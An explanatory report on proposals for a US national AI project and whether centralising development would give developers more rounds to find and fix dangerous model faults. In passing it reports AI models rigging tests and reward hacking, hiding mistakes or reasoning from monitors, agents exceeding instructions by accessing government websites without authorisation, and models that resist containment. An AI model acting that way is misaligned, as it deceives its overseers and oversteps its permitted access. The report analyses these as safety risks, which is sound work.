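# Government-led AI projects and the time they leave for safety work

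## What are a government-led AI project and safety iteration time?

A government-led AI project, or national project, is a single effort through which a government carries out or directs all of its country's frontier AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States, private companies develop these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is far better than the best human experts at nearly all of those tasks. People who want the government to take charge often invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The best-known proposal came from a US congressional commission in November 2024.

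Safety iteration time is the time developers have to find and fix dangerous faults in their models. The useful measure is how many complete attempts at a fix they can make before a fault could do irreversible harm. A government-led project could change both how fast models become more capable and how fast people repair them. Researchers disagree about whether the net effect would be more attempts or fewer.

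### Degrees of state involvement

A government can intervene heavily in AI companies without running a national project. In the mildest form of intervention, it tests and regulates while the companies keep building. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that the order didn't tell companies which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an order of June 2026 rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary way for companies to give federal agencies 30 days' access to a model before release.

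Regulation can also restrict a company's decisions much more tightly. That same month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5, because of a government order to keep the technology from foreign nationals. The article also reports that OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 days later at the administration's request, and that the government lifted the curbs on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

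Contracts and minority stakes come next, with the state acting as a customer or a shareholder. The BNN Bloomberg headline refers to talks, first reported by the Financial Times, in which OpenAI discussed giving the government 5% of the company and proposed that its rivals do the same. There was a precedent in the chip industry, where Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 9.9% of its shares.

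Compelling companies to supply the government is a bigger step. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President could require businesses to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work when national defense called for it (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the bill named in that title would extend them by five years. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which did not want the military using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It is unclear whether the law would have allowed this. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what exactly the government demands, and that some of the statute's ambiguities help the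 government while others help Anthropic. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and had moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Hastings-Woodhouse places the single national project at the extreme end of the range of government control. It differs from the other arrangements in that no frontier development continues outside it. The government might employ the researchers itself or direct companies that keep their own names and staff.

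In an international project, several states would build frontier AI together. No such project exists, and some proposals that sound similar do not call for one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that states build the means to stop frontier development everywhere and eventually use them, but it does not propose a joint laboratory. The inspection body that an OpenAI executive has suggested, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would not build models either.

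According to the Cairo Review, the US government will probably move along this range in stages and consider outright seizure only if the milder measures fail or a crisis hits.

### Ownership, control and consolidation

People often conflate ownership, control and consolidation when they argue about "nationalization". Ownership concerns who holds the shares, and nationalization, strictly, means the state taking ownership. Control concerns who decides what developers train, test and release. Consolidation concerns how many organisations do the work.

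Sources use "soft" nationalization and similar phrases to mean different things. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. The Cairo Review uses nearly the same phrase for growing government authority over companies that stay in private hands. Someone could easily favour one of these arrangements and oppose the other.

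In real cases, the three do not always occur together. Intel's agreement gave the government a large stake but no board seat, governance rights or information rights. Under the Fable 5 order, the government determined who could use Anthropic's models even though it owned none of the company. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would combine ownership with some control. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time tax that would move 50% of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund, whose commissioners could use their votes to block company decisions. The companies would remain separate and could keep competing.

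In theory, the government could also consolidate AI development without taking ownership of companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The result would be much like nationalization. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

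| Case | Government ownership | Government control | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel share purchase, 2025 | 9.9% | None | None |
| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | None | Over who could use the models | None |
| Sanders bill, June 2026 | 50% | Partial, through voting shares | None |
| Government monopoly of computing power (hypothetical) | None | Over all frontier training | Full |
| Private merger of all frontier developers (hypothetical) | None | None | Full |

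Of the three, ownership probably matters least for safety work. Consolidation affects whether domestic companies have anyone to race against, and control determines who can order a delay. Ownership has a less direct effect, by giving a government with a large stake a financial reason to want quick releases.

### Why developers learn by trial and correction

A model picks up its abilities and habits during training, and its developers discover most of them afterwards, by testing it and watching people use it. They can't calculate these in advance the way an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before it is built. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even the developers, and that they do not understand well how performance depends on the amount of computing used in training.

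These faults include deception, "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted, and weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some faults are found late. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 ready for release when the government said it had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. Press reports said the warning came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, while Anthropic said the problem was limited.

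Trial and error works as long as people survive their mistakes and can fix them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that it may not work for AI more powerful than its makers, because losing control of such AI would be irreversible. Developers would have to learn from weaker models beforehand and hope that the lessons carry over.

Gradual progress seems to offer some protection, because if each model is only slightly stronger than the one before, a dangerous tendency should first appear in a mild form that developers can study while it is still harmless. But small steps can still follow one another quickly. Suppose a company's testers find that a model sometimes hides mistakes from the people supervising it. The company could hold back the next model until it understands why. If a competitor is a few weeks behind, though, the company may lose customers and its lead by waiting, so it has good reason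 to suppress the visible behaviour and carry on. The competitor faces the same choice when its own tests reveal a problem.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats this pressure as a main drawback of having several projects. It argues that racing makes it harder to invest in safety, and harder to pause in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. The note also suggests that competition can help, because rivals have a motive to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

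### The correction round and the correction window

A correction round is one full cycle of dealing with a fault. Take a model that writes software and has learned to rig the tests that check its work:

1. Detection: someone notices the rigged tests.
2. Reporting: the finding reaches people who can act on it.
3. Finding the cause: researchers work out, say, that training rewarded passed tests whether or not the software worked.
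4. Fixing: the developer changes the training or adds a safeguard.
5. Testing the fix: testers check that the model has stopped cheating and has not merely become better at concealing it.

The last step is the most tempting to skip, because the problem appears to be gone by then. A developer who skips it saves time but has not completed a round.

A delay at any step holds up everything after it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams in a national project report to its leadership at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever computing power grows by a set amount or a model shows a capability on a prepared list. The extra reports matter because, with quarterly reports alone, a fault that testers found the day after one report could take almost three months to reach the leadership.

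The correction window runs from when a fault in a model can first be detected to when a model with that fault could do irreversible harm. A developer who isn't looking for the fault uses up the window without starting a round. The window may also close before any public release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a sufficiently powerful model might escape its developers' control during training, or that someone might steal a model used only inside the company.

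With T for the length of the window, c for the length of one round and n for the number of rounds that fit, the relation is:

n = T / c

If a window lasts 18 months and each round takes 3 months, developers get 6 rounds. They can gain rounds by lengthening the window or shortening each round. A reform that doubled both the window and the time per round would still give them 6 rounds.

The formula helps keep the argument clear, but it is not an established measure. Nobody can measure T directly, because that would require knowing in advance when a given fault becomes catastrophic. T also differs from fault to fault. Developers can work on several faults at once, so n, which counts successive attempts at one problem, is a poor measure of the total safety work under way.

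A more serious difficulty is that rounds differ in value, because some faults may appear only in stronger models. Testers get little practice at catching deception from a model too weak to deceive them, and they could learn less from five careful rounds on such models than from one round on a model near the danger point. Time for safety work may therefore be worth more late in development than early.

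No one knows how many rounds would be enough, either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI broadly safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it is easy, two or three rounds might be enough. If it is close to impossible, extra rounds would mainly help by showing developers that they ought to stop.

### What a national project could change

A single project affects T most directly by reducing racing between companies. It would have no domestic rival, although Forethought notes that teams inside it might still compete. The effect on racing between states is harder to predict. Pooling the country's computing power could speed up American development and so increase the US lead, the time by which the US is ahead of its nearest rival. A larger lead would allow a longer wait later on. However, China might respond by centralizing its own work, and the US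 lead could then stay the same or shrink.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. They compare a US national project with continued light regulation, and list corporate racing among the drawbacks of light regulation and an arms race among those of the project. In their judgment, the risk of losing control of AI is high in both cases. Their comparison shows how a project could remove the pressure to rush that comes from corporate racing but add pressure from an arms race.

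T also depends on whether leaders are willing to wait. A government that had justified its project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even if it had time to. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to keep the option of abandoning a fast route to AGI if the evidence no longer supports it.

The length of a round, c, depends partly on secrecy and staffing. Classification, the legal restriction of information to people with a security clearance and a work-related need to know it, could keep a fault report from the researcher best placed to explain it. It might also make models harder to steal, which would help preserve the lead. Researchers now spread across rival companies could work on the same fault together, but Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive.

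Access covers computing power and the models. Safety teams in a project with pooled computers could run larger tests if the leadership gave them a share of the machines. Fewer people outside the project would have the technical skill and motive to expose malpractice, so some faults that a rival company would have caught could go unnoticed for longer.

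## Who has proposed a national AI project, and why?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member panel that advises Congress, made the November 2024 proposal. Congress created the commission around the time of the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that legislators wanted it to monitor both China and the executive branch. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations, but it can't make law or fund a programme itself.

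### The commission's 2024 recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The full recommendation, in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is a single paragraph with two specific requests.

The first request was for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding, so that the executive branch could sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies mostly depend on money that Congress grants a year at a time. A company with a multiyear government contract can borrow against it to build data centres that take years to pay for themselves.

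The second was for a "DX" rating. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can require suppliers to fill its orders rated DO before ordinary commercial ones, and those rated DX before both. The commission wanted the defense secretary to give the DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could presumably include chips and electrical equipment as well as finished servers. If chips were scarce, developers outside the programme would have to wait for theirs. An extreme version of this would resemble the monopoly of computing power that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, but the commission did not propose going that far.

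The recommendation probably does not amount to a national project in the strict sense. The commission wrote of contracts with multiple companies and did not ask them to merge or give up their own frontier work. It did not name an agency to run the programme or say who would decide when to train the next model. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the commission gave no specific funding plans. If Congress had followed the text literally, it could have paid several companies to race one another.

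The commission's goal is also ambiguous. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part fits the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence. Forethought considers the period between the two especially valuable for safety work, but a programme aiming for superintelligence has no obvious reason to pause during that period.

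The recommendation contains no safety conditions, such as tests before training or release, an independent body to examine the models, or a rule about when to slow down. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission treats AI safety mainly as a diplomatic matter. It recounts that China attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and that US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and it calls China's engagement "surface-level". It also reports that experts in both countries worry about AI pushing military leaders into hasty decisions during a crisis, so the commissioners knew of these dangers when they recommended a race.

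The commission justified its proposal by arguing that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would gain military and economic advantages far into the century, especially where moving first matters. According to Digital Watch, Commissioner Jacob Helberg also warned publicly that China was making rapid advances towards AGI, and he suggested streamlining the regulation of data centres. Whether China was racing towards AGI is disputed.

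According to the commission's own evidence, the United States already led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. The chapter cites technology insiders and engineers who told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, who put the gap at two years or more. This lead weakens the case for treating speed as so urgent that safety conditions could wait, though it doesn't make the recommendation unreasonable, since a country can lose a lead.

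USCC's chapter also describes inefficiencies in China's state-directed innovation. It cites researchers who found that most Chinese government investment funds fall short of their ambitions, partly because of bureaucracy and unrealistic goals. These findings count against state direction, and USCC does not explain how an American programme would avoid the same problems. Defenders of such a programme could reply that the United States would be hiring companies that already lead the field, whereas Chinese officials were often trying to create such companies.

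All twelve members voted to approve the report. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists the AGI programme first among ten key recommendations, out of 32 in total. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) presented the unanimous vote as a sign of bipartisan consensus on China policy. That reading is probably right, but the vote is little evidence of how carefully each member had thought about AGI, because the long report also covered trade, Taiwan and much else.

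### What Congress and the commission did next

Congress has not set up the programme. Its closest step was a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 that required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. The committee's job is to study where the technology is going and how the military should adopt and oversee it, and does not include building a model.

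The political climate had not been hostile to the idea. Axios (2025), introducing an interview that February with Kuiken and fellow commissioner Randall Schriver, described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. But a legislator who wants to beat China could equally conclude that the government should stay out of the companies' way instead of running a central programme.

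The commission seems to have dropped the idea as well. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, but no equivalent for AGI. On AI, the commission concentrated on chips. It wanted export-controlled advanced chips to carry tracking technology, and it wanted customers in countries such as China to rent the most powerful chips through the cloud instead of buying them. One recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't be certain that the commission dropped AGI entirely.

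The commission published its next report on 18 November 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes its 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. The commission now worried about Americans using Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. It proposed independent security assessments and time-limited permits for their use in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity needed in the United States.

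The shift may have happened because the commission changed its view of the competition. A staff paper from March 2026, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), still quotes the 2024 definition of AGI, but it focuses on the risk that China could gain an advantage by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data. Controls on the computing power used for training might not prevent that, and reaching AGI first might not either. A change of leadership doesn't explain the shift, because USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair, the same two commissioners who had discussed the AGI recommendation with Axios.

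### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration has compared a quite different project to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and described it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the wartime project. The order put the mission under the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

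The mission is meant to speed up scientific research. The order required the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories, and to develop AI models and agents that could use them. Researchers would apply the system to problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem.

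The mission does not consolidate frontier AI development. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies supply models and expertise to the mission but otherwise continue to compete with one another. The order does not let the Energy Secretary decide which models they train or when they release them, and the government takes no shares in them.

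The mission therefore barely changes the pressure on companies to skip safety work. It could still make a later national project easier by giving government laboratories some of the secure computing facilities such a project would need and experience working with frontier developers.

### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

In June 2024, five months before the commission's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner published the fullest argument for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on where AI was heading. He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, until the company dismissed him that spring. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it was the least bad option.

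His reasoning across the series goes roughly as follows:

1. AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Huge numbers of copies could then squeeze many years of progress into one, and superintelligence would follow soon after.
2. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage.
3. Private companies can't protect it. Their security is too weak to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and China could steal the models or the methods behind them.
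4. Private companies shouldn't command it either. Elected leaders control the armed forces through a chain of command, with Congress and the courts as checks, and nobody would accept a chief executive with a private nuclear arsenal.
5. The jump to superintelligence will be dangerous and confusing. Commercial rivals would be making decisions about it under pressure, while a government project with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead for safety work.
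6. Once officials grasp all this, they will act quickly. Aschenbrenner compares the change to early 2020, when governments went from largely ignoring Covid to shutting down their countries within weeks.

He imagines the leading AI laboratories and cloud providers agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to join a single effort, rather than the government simply seizing them. Their relationship with the government would resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous build-up of chips and electricity. Allied democracies would also take part, and private companies would still sell civilian products based on the technology.

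This plan is a national project in the full sense, and it gives safety a place that the commission's version does not. The third step, better security, would lengthen the time available for correction even if the government changed nothing else. If China can steal each new model as soon as it exists, the United States has no lead to use for safety work, however much it spends.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it moves from government involvement to a single merged project. The government could require separate companies to guard their models, vet their staff and use protected data centres, and could forbid them to train certain models without permission. Steps 3 and 4 therefore support strict regulation about as well as they support a merger. The case for a single project also depends on the race between companies being too dangerous for rules to control, and on the people in charge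 being willing to wait when waiting means giving something up.

So far, events have matched only part of his forecast. The government intervened forcefully in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, but it has not brought the developers together. It could still do so within the period he predicted.

### Gladstone AI's security case

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris examined the practical side of such a project in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The State Department had earlier commissioned their company, Gladstone AI, to write a report on catastrophic AI risks. For the 2025 report, they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces and intelligence personnel, staff at leading AI laboratories, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers.

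They concluded that a superintelligence project built on existing infrastructure would be easy to sabotage or steal from. In one scenario, an attack costing around $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months or more. Many critical components come from China, which might delay replacements or tamper with parts before delivery. Interviewees also described lax security at the laboratories.

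The Harrises want the government and industry to start building secure facilities early, since adding protection to a finished data centre is slow and sometimes impractical. They worry that a sufficiently capable model might try to get out of its developers' control, so the facilities would have to contain the model as well as keep out spies and other intruders. They also want checks on the project's leaders, because anyone who controlled superintelligence could use it to seize power.

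Their interviews are good evidence for some of these claims and poor evidence for others. A person who has broken into protected buildings for a living can recognize a vulnerable data centre and may know unpublished methods. But readers often can't identify the interviewees or check their accounts, and people with such careers may be inclined to see threats everywhere. Most importantly, expertise in sabotage doesn't by itself qualify someone to judge whether the government should merge the AI companies.

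Aschenbrenner argues that the government would bring security to the project, but the Harrises point out in their report that it would at first depend on the same buildings, suppliers and staff as the companies do now, so it might be most exposed in its first years. If the government announced the project before fixing the weaknesses in these, the project could attract more attacks without being any better able to resist them.

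### Public ownership

Several people urged public ownership of AI in 2026 for reasons that have little to do with beating China. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would put half of the largest companies' stock into a public fund, chiefly so that the public shares in the wealth if AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich. The fund could use its votes to block a dangerous decision, but whether it did would depend on how its commissioners weighed the danger against the value of the fund's shares.

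Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) are more concerned with who AI serves. They have argued for several years that democracies need "public AI", which public institutions would develop in the open and make available to everyone. A small example already exists in Switzerland, where two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model well short of the frontier, in 2025. A public developer of this kind could give outside researchers a model to study in full, but it would not slow the private companies working on stronger ones.

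The journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for public ownership in 2026. Like Aschenbrenner, he rejects leaving AI to private owners. But Ackerman has spent much of his career documenting abuses by American security agencies, including in his book *Reign of Terror* (2021). His reporting gives readers good reason to worry about a secret project run by the national security establishment, which is close to what Aschenbrenner proposes.

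### Central control as a way to stop

Some safety researchers are also interested in central control because it could make AI development easier to halt. A pause among four leading companies requires a law that binds them all or an agreement that each believes the others will keep, while a single project needs only one decision. Its leaders could also stop sooner, because they wouldn't have to negotiate with rivals while the time left to correct mistakes ran out.

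A single project also makes it easier to continue by mistake. When several companies work separately, one can refuse to take a step that the others consider safe, and its refusal may draw attention to the danger. In a single project, researchers who disagree with the leaders have nowhere else to do frontier work. The decision whether to continue then depends on those leaders, who may have staked their careers on reaching AGI.

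The halt that Barnett and Scher propose would not require governments to build AI themselves, so it would avoid creating a state laboratory with a strong interest in continuing development. But governments would have to monitor many developers from outside, which makes it harder to see what they are doing.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Control over developers | Provision for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
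| USCC, 2024 | Reach AGI before China | Contracts and priority orders | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Keep superintelligence secure and under US command | Developers join one government-led effort | Strong security; part of the US lead used for safety work |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Protect a superintelligence project from sabotage, theft and misuse | One heavily guarded effort | Containment of models; checks on leaders |
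| Sanders bill, 2026 | Share AI's profits | Votes attached to a 50% stake | Fund could vote to block company decisions |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Speed up scientific research | None over frontier development | Security rules for the government's own platform |

### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects to almost any form of state control of AI. He has argued for years that giving a central authority such a powerful technology is a serious danger in itself. A government that ran the only frontier project would be developer, customer and regulator at once. If its engineers found a fault shortly before an important deadline, the officials running the project would decide whether to disclose it, and disclosure would make their project look bad.

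Competition may also help reveal mistakes. Separate companies try different training methods and safeguards, so when one approach fails, researchers can compare it with the others. A single project might choose one method early and have everybody use it. Its researchers could then complete many rounds of corrections and still miss a flaw that all their models shared.

Thierer's argument is strongest for faults that developers can survive and learn from. It is weaker where one company's mistake could harm everyone, because more developers means more chances for such a mistake. Companies also don't automatically share what they learn, so a good safeguard may stay inside the company that invented it.

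Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept that the government should do something ambitious. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, a research organisation, they argue that the Apollo programme is a better model than the Manhattan Project. Apollo had a public goal and was run by a civilian agency. About 20,000 companies and universities contributed to it, and much of what they learned spread through the economy.

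The Apollo program also paused to fix safety problems while the United States was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA stopped crewed Apollo flights for about 20 months while investigators looked for the causes and engineers redesigned the spacecraft, replacing the hatch and removing flammable materials. Congress held public hearings. The United States still reached the Moon in 1969.

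The Apollo example is encouraging, but the programme paused only after three people died. Engineers had known that pure oxygen was a fire hazard and went ahead with the test anyway. An AI project might not get a comparable warning, or its leaders might be able to explain it away. Apollo was also a large government programme with a deadline set by the president, so it is a better argument against secrecy than against central direction.

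The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who studies efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is among the critics of the nuclear analogy. The two technologies differ in ways that matter for a national project. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track, whereas someone who steals an AI model can copy it in moments. In 1942 the government had to create a nuclear industry almost from nothing, but AI companies already exist and have plenty of money. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than twice the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's dollars.

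The Manhattan Project's scientists also knew what they were trying to build and could tell when they had succeeded, whereas AI developers don't agree on what would count as AGI. AI developers are less able to rule out disaster, too. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and later work supported him. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligent model, so an AI project that moved at the Manhattan Project's pace would lack one of its most important safeguards.

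## Would one project end the race between companies?

A national project would remove most of the commercial race between American developers, because they would stop competing for customers. It would have much less effect on developers abroad, and it might not reduce the pressure to build stronger models for use inside the project. The time it would add for safety work depends partly on how much of the current rush comes from commercial competition.

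### How competition shortens the correction window

Competition leaves companies less time to fix dangerous flaws in their models because it leads them to build stronger models sooner. Suppose a company discovers in March that its newest model deceives its supervisors, and it expects to have a model powerful enough to make such deception catastrophic a year later. If fear of a rival leads the company to build that model by September, it has six months to solve the problem instead of twelve.

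A company that pauses alone can lose customers to a rival with a better model. Its investors may doubt that it will grow as promised, and researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may leave. It also has to pay for computers that it isn't using to train new models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering documents, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even without a pause, safeguards can take up a lot of computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

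These costs wouldn't necessarily ruin a company. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic is profitable and has $131 billion on hand, so it could probably survive a fairly long pause. The more serious risk is that it would lose its place at the frontier.

The way to end a race depends on what each company would do if it trusted the others to wait. If it would wait too, the companies are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and they mainly need a way to check that everyone is waiting. If it would rather keep going, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and someone has to enforce an agreement to wait. Merging the companies would solve the problem in either case, but it is a drastic remedy if inspections would be enough.

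### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, and made explicit that its safeguards can depend on what other developers do. The section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

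Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions make it less permissive than a simple right to copy a careless rival, but they still let the rival influence the standard. If that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be stronger and still fairly weak. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A company under pressure could easily persuade itself that a second dangerous model adds little to the danger from the first.

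Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe as a commitment to pause. The pledge was part of its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the protections each would require. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

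Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it had changed its policy in anticipation of what rivals might do.

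Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to competition, but also to the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. One attempt to settle the question for biological weapons involved a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also blamed slow government action and said that some of the protections it had once envisaged might be impossible for one company to provide. A national project might help with security against foreign intelligence services, but it would not speed up the biology experiments.

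The current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
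| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table includes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April it revised the policy to make clear that it might, but the company would decide at the time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now trust no laboratory's safety promises. If rivals share that distrust, promises to wait will do little to persuade them to wait too.

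### Companies that did wait

Both companies nevertheless slowed down in autumn 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September after AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. A week later it delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against unauthorized behaviour.

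Anthropic followed at the end of November. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's training delay did not follow a safety incident, as OpenAI's did, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

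These decisions are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which competition prevents any company from stopping. OpenAI paused even though it said doing so hurt its competitive position. But six weeks is a short time for safety work. If a correction round took three months, as in the earlier example, a six-week pause would cover about half of it.

The companies also don't want to keep acting alone. Hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow frontier development, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards. They argued that these would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering documents that Anthropic, too, intends to slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort, though it is willing to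 take smaller steps by itself. Both companies' positions are at least consistent with an assurance game.

### What employees told Axios

Some people inside the companies are less confident that their leaders would wait. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control.

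Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Mills also describes technical problems that could slow correction. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can make a capable model better at reward hacking. Sources said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. This would make it harder for testers to tell whether a supposed fix had stopped the model from cheating. Each round of correction could then take longer, while competition left less time for it.

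OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that its responsibility begins in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model.

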